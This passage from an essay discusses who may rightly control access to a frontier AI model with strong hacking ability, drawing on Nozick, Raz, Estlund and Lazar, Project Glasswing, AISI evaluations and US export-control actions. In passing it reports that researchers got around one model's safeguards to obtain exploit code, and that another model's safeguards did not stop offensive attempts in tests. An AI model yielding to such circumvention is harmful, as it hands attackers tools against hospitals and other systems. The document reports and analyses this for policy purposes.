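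Even if Alder's complaint succeeded, the developer might be able to pay compensation and keep refusing it access to the model. On the Stanford entry's reading, owners who break the proviso must compensate the people they have made worse off but don't have to surrender their property. Nozick is stricter in desperate cases, holding that the owner of an island may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it.

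### Who made the model?

The argument from ownership assumes that the developer made the model, but developers train language models on trillions of words, most of them written by people they did not pay. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 models. They assumed that the writers would type 30 words a minute without stopping to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even then, the text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. The real figure would be far higher. At these rates the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost about $86,000 to write, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing.

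These numbers show how much developers saved, but a large saving doesn't prove a debt. Replacing sunlight would ruin a farmer, yet the farmer owes nobody for it. The case for a debt needs a further premise about the writers' rights. Trystan Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, finds one in Locke. If labour creates ownership, artists have a claim on their pictures, and a company that trains an image generator on them without permission steals the labour. The usual defence is that models don't store copies of the works and that human artists also learn from other people's work. Bozenhard (2026) describes this defence, then looks for a better account of intellectual property.

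Markus Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, thinks that claims by individual authors aren't enough to make the whole case. Companies could pay a licence fee to someone like Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose style image generators often imitated. But most people's data is worth almost nothing on its own, and many wrote it before training data was widely known about. Users of the programming forum Stack Overflow, for instance, spent years answering one another's questions before the company sold AI developers access to the answers.

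Furendal therefore treats the data as a digital commons, a resource that belongs to everyone. It includes the digitised culture that earlier generations left behind, and the algorithms that made it valuable also build on earlier generations' work. Private research also draws on publicly funded science, and universities built most of the notable AI models until the mid-2010s. He compares the companies' use of the commons to enclosure, in which landowners turned England's common land into private property, mostly between about 1600 and 1800. People who lose a commons are due something in return, so he concludes that AI companies should share their gains widely.

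The owner has two replies. The first is that nobody has lost the commons. When a landowner fences a field, the villagers can no longer graze their cows there, but when a company copies a website, the website is still available. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, calls the practice theft but concedes that, in a limited view, the existing commons are untouched. Furendal himself gives the most attractive version of this reply, comparing the data to a stream. The developers build a power station on it and own the electricity, and the water still flows for anyone else who wants to build one.

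His answer is that the supply of good data won't last. The early companies took the data when it was plentiful and cheap, and AI-written text will pollute what comes later. Latecomers would then lose a chance to appropriate, but Nozick's proviso deliberately ignores that kind of loss. The answer is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's expectation that many rivals would soon catch up. Williams points to more immediate damage. Volunteers who check contributions to shared projects are struggling with large amounts of AI-written material, and Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with the help of language models. These people are losing the use of something they had before. But the material comes from customers the developers accepted, so the damage is an odd reason to demand that they accept more.

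The owner's other reply is that using a common input doesn't give others a share in the product. Nozick imagines neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns to entertain the street. When your turn comes after 138 days, you have enjoyed some of the broadcasts from your window, but you never agreed to take part, and he thinks you owe nothing. In a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *Nozick on Our Debt to Society*, he extends this to everything people inherit from earlier generations, including language, and says these benefits do not create "a general floating debt" for society to collect.

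This argument suits a listener at a window better than a developer, because AI companies sent out programs to collect the world's writing. Someone who recorded every broadcast on the street and sold the recordings could hardly claim that the music was forced on him. Nozick's example does not settle whether he would owe the performers anything.

If he would, it's still not clear that he would have to sell a recording to everyone who asked. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors is a payment of this sort, and it left Anthropic with its models and its freedom to choose customers. Furendal limits his own argument in the same way. He takes it to show that fair compensation is due, which a capital grant or basic income might provide without changing who owns the models. Cyril Hedoin reaches a similar conclusion on economic grounds in *On the Production and Dissemination of Knowledge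 in the AI Era*. He doubts that anyone would build these systems without some way of excluding people who don't pay, and he suggests taxing the profits, possibly to fund a basic income. At most, the commons argument would entitle Alder to a small share of the proceeds, and Birch and everyone else would have the same claim.

A bolder version would make the public a part-owner of the model itself. Part-owners normally have a say in what happens to their property, so this would threaten the developer's right to decide alone. But the public would vote on access collectively, and it might well vote against any particular applicant.

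### A hospital at the water hole

The view that an owner may refuse any customer is hard to argue against in ordinary commerce. Anthropic may have been ungenerous when it cut off most of Windsurf's access, but Windsurf had no claim to a competitor's product beyond its contract, and it could offer its users other models. The view also explains why a developer does not need a good reason to refuse. People may decline to sell for silly or selfish reasons, and even supporters of heavy taxes on AI companies can accept that.

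The hospital's case is different because it could lose protection. Once attackers can use models like Mythos, a hospital without one may be less safe than it was before such models existed. It may also be safer, if a Glasswing partner has fixed its software. Under Nozick's theory, the net effect on the hospital's safety is irrelevant. The developer took nothing that the hospital was using, and Nozick holds that all enforceable natural duties are duties not to do things to others, so the developer is as free to leave the hospital undefended as it was to cut off Windsurf. He accepts the equivalent for medicine, since his researcher wrongs nobody by holding the entire supply of something that others need to stay alive.

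Many people will find that conclusion much harder to accept than the one about Windsurf, and the water hole helps to explain why. Suppose travellers dying of thirst reach two sources of water in a desert, one a natural spring and the other a well its owner dug through rock that nobody else would have drilled. Nozick's proviso restrains the owner of the spring but apparently lets the digger charge any price. Anyone who thinks the digger must also let the travellers drink believes in a duty that doesn't depend on where the water came from. A developer could have this kind of duty to a hospital that has no other way of finding its security flaws before attackers do, and having built the system itself would not remove that duty.

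The owner can say that this is a duty of charity, which nobody may enforce, although the law already requires some businesses to serve all comers. A developer also has an excuse that the digger lacks, because someone with access to Mythos might use it to attack another hospital, while a traveller can't use a drink of water to rob the next traveller.

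## The view that developers may restrict access to prevent harm

A developer has a reason to refuse access to Mythos if a customer might use it to attack a hospital. The reason is the safety of third parties, which has little to do with who owns the model. Someone who accepts this reason can agree that developers owe money to the people who wrote their training text, or even that the public owns part of each model, and still think that Anthropic shouldn't give a tool for breaking into computers to everyone who asks.

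This view is more demanding than the owner's view. Nozick's owner may refuse access for a silly reason, but a developer that refuses in order to prevent harm must be right that refusing prevents some. The view also does not justify cutting off access for commercial reasons, as happened to Windsurf.

### Lending a tool without giving it away

Toby Shevlane named this approach in *Structured Access* (2022). A developer lets people use its system through an interface that the developer controls, instead of giving them a copy. The controls should prevent harmful uses and stop users from getting around them by modifying the system or building their own version. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

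Shevlane starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file, which people can copy, and a tool. A developer that shares only information about a model can't separate good uses from bad ones, because anyone who knows enough to run it can run it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes gave offensive replies. They published the model but held back the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either couldn't generate any text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had a fully working chatbot. Shevlane puts OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in the same category, since the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at fake news.

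A developer that keeps the model on its own computers can restrict its use more precisely. To stop people from using a language model for medical diagnosis, it can vet users and turn away those who want a diagnostic tool, without removing medicine from the training text. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order. Most orders serve useful research, but the laboratories have to screen them because someone could order DNA for a biological weapon.

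Shevlane expected the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers' hands, and replied in part that it doesn't have to. A government or an independent body could set the rules, and a shared platform could host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who gets which abilities. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a later version that takes the decision away from developers altogether. Regulators would sort AI systems into three tiers and set the conditions for using each.

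Shevlane also doubts that giving everyone a technology spreads power evenly. Handcuffs are easy to buy, but they mainly help police officers, who have the legal right to make arrests. Similarly, an employee can't simply put the boss under AI surveillance. In Hohfeld's terms, publishing a model gives each user a freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how others use it. A hospital that downloaded the model would have no say in whether a criminal could download it too. Supporters of open models answer that the freedom is valuable in itself, but Shevlane's point shows that openness and collective control are different goals.

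### Which defenders go first

In 2025 policy researchers developed a version of this idea for cybersecurity, called differential access. It aims to give defenders earlier or fuller access than attackers, so developers must supply defenders as well as refuse attackers. A developer that withholds a strong model from everyone leaves defenders worse off if a hostile state builds or steals a similar one.

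The developer first measures what the model can do, on a scale from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced state. If the model scores low, the developer should promote it widely. If it scores in the middle, the developer should manage access through tiers, and if it scores at the top, the developer should deny access by default and make exceptions for a few defenders. The model's highest score in any area determines how access is handled, so a model that is mediocre at most things but superb at breaking into networks is restricted according to its skill at breaking into networks.

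The scheme then ranks defenders by how critical they are (how much other people rely on them) and how mature they are (how secure they are and how readily they could use the model). Every candidate should also meet a minimum standard that includes moderate security, no history of malicious behaviour and a way of monitoring how its staff use the model.

| Group | Critical? | Mature? | Examples | Priority |
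| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Keystone defenders** | Yes | Yes | Makers of major operating systems, large cloud companies | First |
| **Low-maturity critical actors** | Yes | No | Many operators of power and water systems | First, with extra help |
| **Force multipliers** | Less so | Yes | Independent security researchers | Second |

Most of Project Glasswing's launch partners belong in the top row. A hospital with old software and a small security team probably belongs in the second, which is a better position than it had in April. But the hospitals that most need help are also the most likely to fail the minimum standard. Whoever runs the model could instead use it on the hospital's behalf, for instance by staging a mock attack and reporting the weaknesses. Anthropic took a similar approach in August when it decided to provide patches and alerts without direct access.

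### Raz on when to defer

Differential access helps a developer decide whom to admit, but it doesn't settle whether the people left out have any duty to respect the decision. The most helpful theory on that question is Joseph Raz's account of authority, which he calls the service conception.

Raz illustrates his account of authority with two people who take a dispute they can't settle to an arbitrator. The dependence thesis says the arbitrator should decide on the basis of reasons that already apply to the two of them, such as who promised what. The normal justification thesis says they should defer when they are likely to follow those reasons better by accepting the ruling as binding than by each trying to work out the answer alone. Under the pre-emption thesis, once they should defer, the ruling replaces some of those reasons, so the loser can't weigh it alongside everything else and decide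 again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that pre-emption has limits, because even a legitimate authority can't rightfully order just anything.

On this theory, the reasons that count are the ones people actually have, including moral reasons they would rather ignore. Authority can also vary from person to person. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz says that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, even if nearly everyone else is.

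### A partner, an excluded hospital and an attacker

A security engineer at a company in Project Glasswing has reason to protect her company's customers and to keep the model away from people who would misuse it. Anthropic can monitor misuse of its models across many organisations, which she can't, so she will probably serve those aims better by following its rules on logins and monitoring than by inventing her own. Raz's theory therefore supports Anthropic's authority over her in that narrow area. But the theory matters least in her case, because her company agreed to the rules.

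A developer can be justified in excluding a hospital even if its director never agreed to the restriction. Suppose 1,000 hospitals want the model, and each one that uses it safely avoids $100,000 of expected damage. Five of them would let an attacker obtain it, and each leak would do $50 million of damage to other people. Admitting every hospital would avoid about $100 million of damage and cause $250 million, so a developer that can't tell which five are careless should refuse them all.

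Now a partner offers to lend the director its login. She is sure that her hospital isn't one of the five, but the directors of those five are presumably just as sure about theirs. If she knows only the average risk, one in 200, then using the login would cause $250,000 of expected damage to avoid $100,000, and she would do better to treat the refusal as binding. The two amounts are equal at a risk of about one in 500. If a thorough audit has put her hospital's risk at one in 1,000, the expected damage falls to $50,000, and she does better by relying on her own judgement. She is then in the pharmacologist's position. She may have other reasons to turn the login down, since the partner would be breaking its promise to Anthropic, but those reasons don't come from any authority that Anthropic has over her.

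The developer's policy can therefore be correct and still not satisfy the normal justification thesis for some of the people it excludes. The dependence thesis is harder for the developer to satisfy, because a refusal in April could hardly reflect the particular circumstances of a hospital that had no way to apply. Refusals under the October vetting programme fit the dependence thesis better.

The theory does not have this problem with a would-be attacker. He has conclusive reasons not to break into hospitals, whether or not those reasons motivate him, and he would comply with them far better if he accepted Anthropic's refusal as final. But he would also comply with them better if he obeyed his mother, or any honest stranger who told him to stop. If the normal justification thesis were sufficient for authority, almost everyone would have authority over an attacker.

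### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund thinks that arguments of this kind are missing a step. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he calls it the expert/boss fallacy to conclude that other people have to obey someone because that person knows best. They can always answer, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund accepts that some people know better than others, but he thinks that power over people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are, as they do about how dangerous Mythos is.

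Raz later added a second condition, that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse doesn't meet this condition, but securing hospital networks probably does. The condition rules out the worst cases of expert rule, but it doesn't explain why a particular expert who is right should be in charge, especially when several experts are right.

Estlund himself accepts that some authority doesn't depend on consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to do as she says so that they can help the wounded. It would be wrong of him to refuse, and Estlund concludes that refusing doesn't release him from her authority. A developer that found its model could break into most of the world's computers might see itself in the flight attendant's position. The comparison has some force for the first weeks of Project Glasswing, but the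 passenger can see the wreckage, while the organisations left out had to take Anthropic's word for much of the danger.

A better reply is that a developer can refuse access without claiming authority over anyone. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man whose friend lends him weapons, goes mad and then asks for them back. The man shouldn't return them, even though they belong to the friend. He can keep them without claiming authority over his friend, just as the DNA laboratory can turn down an alarming order without claiming authority over its customer. Anthropic's position looks even easier to defend, because the hospital never owned the model.

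This seems right, and it answers Estlund, but it gives developers less than they may want. The man with the weapons has a liberty to withhold them, and perhaps a duty, but he has no power to bind his friend. His liberty lasts only as long as handing over the weapons would be dangerous. A developer that relies on the comparison therefore has to show that its model is dangerous and that withholding it does some good.

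### Was Mythos dangerous?

The best independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale to the public.

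The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but drew no conclusion about whether it could beat good defences. Many hospitals lack good defences. A newer version of Mythos later completed all of the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

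The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project a fantastic public relations move and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. AISI's results don't settle whether he is right about Mythos, because it tested mainly attacks. Mozilla's experience is evidence against him. According to Anthropic, Mozilla's engineers fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as they had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

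### Finding flaws and fixing them

The window that Anthropic hoped to give defenders was only useful if they fixed things while it was open.

Companies that repair their own code seem to have done so. One Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

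By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, and they had patched 75. Anthropic expected many more patches, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some had already asked it to slow its reports, because a serious flaw took about two weeks to patch and they couldn't keep up.

The later figures are worse. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), written by Patrick Garrity for the security company VulnCheck, tracks the public ledger in which Anthropic records these flaws. Between 8 September and 2 November, findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966, while fixes rose from 202 to 217. Garrity calls this a staggering failure. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's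 scanning service and confirmed only six, all of low severity.

Garrity's comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic itself found in open-source software, and leaves out those that partners found and fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the ledger's total. The 37,966 findings probably also include many that nobody has checked, as the equivalent figure in May did. Even so, Anthropic had sent maintainers about 530 serious flaws by May, and by November they had fixed only 217 flaws. The head start helped software with paid engineers much more than software without them.

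Schneier also complains that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust. It has good reason to withhold them, because attackers could exploit a published flaw that nobody has fixed. Anthropic (2026) now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding when it logs it, so that anyone can check later that the company hasn't altered the record. But the fingerprints don't help outsiders judge today how many of the unpublished findings are serious.

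VulnCheck also counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number used would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, and the count isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

### How long the restriction held

The restriction may have partly failed almost at once. Later in April, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos in the systems of one of its outside vendors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Bloomberg had reported that a small group of people had gained access. Anthropic said it had so far found no sign of a breach beyond the vendor. The episode supports keeping the list of organisations with access short,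 since the model can leak from any of them, but it also shows that a short list does not guarantee against unauthorised access.

Competitors caught up faster than Anthropic's estimate of six to twelve months. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. OpenAI was careful too, but if it had released a model that strong without safeguards, Anthropic's restraint would have protected very few people.

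Open-weight models are the harder problem because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, and their developers can't take them back. AISI compared the best open models with older closed ones and found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and from about seven months earlier on simulated network attacks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the newer gap held, open models would have matched Mythos Preview some time between August and November 2026, although AISI warned that its figures don't predict how quickly they would reproduce a jump as large as April's.

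CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI and found it significantly weaker than the latest frontier models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. But TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* noted that the model's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting offensive operations in the tests.

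In October Kimi's developer, Moonshot, restricted its own next model differently, by removing hacking material from the training data, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version trained with that material. Moonshot said it didn't want its open models to push the limits of what attackers could do. This method excludes nobody, but it also makes the model less useful to hospitals looking for security flaws in their own systems.

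Some observers think these restrictions can't work for long. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors an unwinnable battle, and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their desk. He concedes that the open models of June couldn't run a whole attack unaided and mostly helped people who were already experts. If he is right, the restriction still did some good by delaying that world, as long as defenders used the delay. His argument is stronger against keeping the restriction once comparable open models exist, because it would then mostly hold back people who follow the rules.

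### Caution and scarce computers

Anthropic also had self-interested reasons to keep Mythos Preview to a few customers. Schneier told the Financial Times that the company was already straining to meet demand for its coding agent and wouldn't have had the computing capacity for a general release. Waters, in *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, adds that scarcity can support higher profit margins, and that a model too dangerous to sell creates a mystique that is useful to a company preparing to go public. OpenAI offered a similar model to a limited group within about a week. Waters thinks outsiders can't tell how much of this is caution and how much is self-interest.

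That was a fair judgement in April, but later events provide a little more evidence. Scarce computing power may well have shaped the first two months of the restriction. Since June, however, Fable and Mythos have been versions of one model and have needed much the same computing power, so a shortage can't explain why Fable blocks high-risk security work and Mythos doesn't. When capacity was the problem, Anthropic said so and charged subscribers extra for Fable 5.

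Commercial interest is harder to rule out in cases like Fable's filter against copying by rival developers. Shevlane would count the filter as a safety measure, because a copy would lack the original's safeguards. But any company with competitors would want such a filter, whatever it thought about safety.

How much a developer's mixed motives matter depends on what it is claiming. A DNA laboratory that rejects a suspicious order on a day when it is also overbooked has done nothing wrong, because the order was suspicious. Similarly, a developer with mixed motives may still withhold a dangerous model. Mixed motives do more to weaken its claim that other people must defer to its decisions. On Raz's account, people should defer only if the developer is likely to judge the reasons that apply to them better than they would themselves, and a company that profits from some of its refusals is a less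 reliable judge of those reasons. The director of a hospital that has been denied access can't tell which refusals are profitable.

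## The view that only public bodies may decide who gets access

Some philosophers would deny that Anthropic had the right to decide which hospitals get Mythos even if it had nothing to gain from its refusals and judged every security risk correctly, because nobody outside the company gave it that job. They think the right to exercise power over people comes from those people, usually through a government they can vote out, so a company can't earn it by choosing well.

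### Why authorisation matters

Lazar's third question about power is who has the right to hold it. Lazar starts with why it is bad to be in someone's power even if that person uses it kindly. It limits people's liberty, because someone else decides which options they have, and it undermines their equal standing, because only one side can shape the other's life. The community as a whole loses too. Societies develop roles, norms, incentives and institutions over time, mostly without planning to, and these shape what everyone can do and believe. A community governs itself to the extent that it has some say over these structures, and it loses that say when people it never chose control them.

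Authorisation addresses equality and self-government fairly directly. If an official has power over the townspeople only because they gave it to her and can take it back, each side has some power over the other, and the townspeople still govern their common life through her. Authorisation does less to protect liberty, since an elected mayor can still interfere in people's lives. To protect liberty, Lazar relies more on limits to power, such as a narrow remit, rules that people know in advance and a way to challenge decisions.

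Lazar compares authorisation to consent. If Ann lets Ben use her car, he does nothing wrong by driving it. But her consent is doubtful if she didn't know what she was agreeing to, and it ends when she withdraws it. Ben should also be able to show a suspicious neighbour that she agreed. Lazar thinks authorisation has similar conditions, so people can't properly authorise power they have no way of checking.

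Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by a secret computerised draw and keeps no record of the result. The next day one of them tells you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop. If she can't show that she is a constable, he thinks the town has failed to give her any authority over you. This condition applies to governments as well as companies.

The theory also gives grounds for complaint to people who were not themselves denied access. Lazar allows that if Anthropic turned away a hospital for excellent reasons, the hospital might have no complaint. But everyone else would still have one, because they share a right to decide who exercises power among them and how.

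Lazar makes an exception for decisions that are properly someone's own, including some benefits that are "entirely within our gift". Anthropic would say that access to Mythos is one of these, and a critic has to show that it isn't before the argument from authorisation can apply to Anthropic. The critic's best evidence is probably that Anthropic's test in June was how catastrophic an attack on an organisation could be. Its choices helped determine which parts of everybody's software got fixed first, whereas a girl's choice of birthday dinner affects nobody outside her family.

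### Deciding in the public's name

The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point in *The Privatized State* (2020), which examines governments that hand public work, such as running prisons and welfare offices, to private organisations. She draws on Immanuel Kant's account of life without a state. Even if everyone meant well, each person would have to act on a private judgement of other people's rights, and everyone would be subject to someone else's will. A state can end this condition because its officials decide under common rules and in the name of everyone, including the people they decide against.

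Cordelli argues that privatisation makes people's rights depend on private judgement again. For example, a contractor who decides whether a benefits claimant has looked hard enough for work has to interpret vague rules. The claimant's rights then depend on the contractor's judgement, even if the contractor does the job well. A government contract doesn't solve this, because on Cordelli's account a government can't transfer the standing to decide for the public to whomever it likes.

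Her argument fits Anthropic imperfectly. Anthropic didn't take over a job from the state, since no public body had been rationing access to models like Mythos, and it didn't claim to speak for the public. A pharmacist who keeps her last boxes of a medicine for the sickest customers chooses among people by need, but she isn't governing them. Anthropic looks more like Cordelli's contractors when its criteria resemble those of a public body, such as a civil defence agency, which might well rank organisations by how many people an attack would harm. And since October Anthropic has reviewed applications for its highest tier with the American government, so its staff now help to decide who may use its strongest tools to test power grids.

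A company might seek the public's authorisation by asking people what they want. Anthropic did something like this in 2023, when it recruited 1,000 Americans to propose rules for Claude and vote on them. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) are sceptical of such exercises, because the company picks the participants and the questions and then decides whether to accept the answers. They think outsiders also need to be able to challenge a company's decisions, which requires groups that can organise, some separation of powers within the company, and information from sources other than the company. A hospital that Anthropic turns down has none of these to hand. It has no obvious way to find the other hospitals that Anthropic refused, and it has to take the company's word for how it treated them.

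Abiri proposes that a body people already accept as authoritative would write the rules in public, the company would apply them, and someone impartial would hear complaints. Anthropic could still run the selfie checks and read the application forms, and would lose only the power to set the rules for access.

### Relief at a company's choice

Writers on AI policy made related arguments about Project Glasswing within weeks of its launch. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published in Just Security, argues that no regulator had the authority to demand that Anthropic hold Mythos back, and that no government could have stopped a general release. It says Anthropic's choices appeared reasonable but raises concerns about the next company's. It proposes that regulators be able to test models before release, much as banking regulators run stress tests, and pause the release of any model that could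 cause a defined amount of harm.

This proposal is about companies that release too much. A regulator with the power to pause releases could stop a reckless company from selling Mythos to everyone, but couldn't make a cautious company sell it to a hospital. The proposal therefore doesn't support an objection to the exclusion itself.

One such argument is that nobody can choose the users of a model like Mythos on technical grounds alone. If Anthropic offered it first to credible defenders, an American company might take that to mean the firms that run large cloud services, while people in a small country might take it to mean the staff of their national cybersecurity agency. If Anthropic then limited access to the agencies of democratic governments, it would have to decide which governments are democratic, what to do when an ally's elections stop being fair, and whom to supply when two groups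 both claim to govern the same country.

Who gets access is a political question, but private organisations often make political decisions. Charities choose which governments to work with, and few people think they need a mandate to do so. The case for public control is stronger when a refusal leaves a country unable to defend its own networks, because Anthropic's decision then affects millions of people who have no other supplier.

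### Good results, and acting in the meantime

Richard Arneson rejects the demand for authorisation. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), he argues that we should judge political arrangements by their results. This applies to democracy too, because a vote is a small share of power over other people and nobody has a basic right to such power. On his view, we should hold elections if they produce more just outcomes over time than the alternatives. If Anthropic's security staff protected patients better than a health ministry could, his theory would support letting Anthropic decide who gets access.

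The theory supports developers less than it seems to, though, because it compares whole arrangements over the long run. One good decision in April is little evidence of how well an arrangement works in which the company with the strongest model chooses the users. A public body that employed the same experts might do better. Arneson and Lazar would disagree about what to do only when an unauthorised body would do better than any authorised one, and even then Lazar accepts that a grave enough need can justify acting without authority.

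A more modest defence of Anthropic is that it may decide who gets access until a public body is ready to. Similarly, when the traffic lights fail at a busy junction, a passer-by may direct the cars. She has no authority, but someone has to do it and she is there. She may do so only if she does no more than the job needs, doesn't wave her friends through first, and stops when the police arrive.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that outside testers find unacceptably risky. But Anthropic would still choose its own customers if government had that power. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether Anthropic favored companies it does business with, since three of the first Glasswing partners were cloud companies that sell its models.

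In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) suggest how a company might be more honest about such a stopgap. They write about the power to stop dangerous training and releases, but their method would also suit vetting customers. A laboratory would begin by publishing who answers for each decision, when the arrangement took effect, some numbers that outsiders can check, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop. It could do this without waiting for its rivals. The next step would be a contract that gave an outsider the power to stop training or releases, followed by a law. If Anthropic took this advice, it could publish how many hospitals had applied, how many it had refused and how many refusals it had reversed.

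Rosenbacke and colleagues found that almost all of the fifty older mechanisms they studied began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. This is encouraging, but because they studied only rules that caught on, their findings can't show how often a temporary private rule stayed in place.

### When the American government decided

In 2026 the American government began to influence who could use frontier models. One can ask of each intervention who authorised it, under what published rule, and how those affected could appeal.

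Soon after Glasswing began, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials seemed to fear that the model would reach the wrong people. They also worried, as any large customer might, that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The White House had no specific legal power to limit access and no stated threshold for doing so, and Anthropic could in theory have refused. The objection didn't last, or at least didn't stop Anthropic from expanding the scheme in June.

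*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, tells officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, with the help of a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else, and work with it to choose the trusted partners who come next. Under the order, the section on this framework may not be read as a licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the President couldn't lawfully have imposed one without a statute.

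An elected president signed this order and the public can read it, so it does better than the request to Anthropic. But officials keep the test secret, and the order gives nobody a right they could enforce in court. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. The companies may know the rules, but a hospital that wants to become a trusted partner is in much the same position as the person facing a litter constable.

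The government's most forceful intervention came on 12 June, when Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

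The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. But Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw in Fable's safeguards helped to make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

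Lutnick relied on an export control law that Congress had passed, so he had some authorisation, but it is doubtful that the law allowed him to go this far. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds in his letter. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which hardly explains a rule that applied to every foreigner. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked this power.

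Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, finds the legal basis plausible but calls the letter "standardless". The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported. A customer with employees in Canada was at least able to sue to have the order struck down, partly on the ground that it went beyond the statute, but a hospital that Anthropic refuses would have trouble finding any law to sue under.

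The government let some American organisations back onto Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. By then it had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In return for the government's decision, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for releasing "future models", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. The government therefore gained influence over later releases that Congress had never voted to give it.

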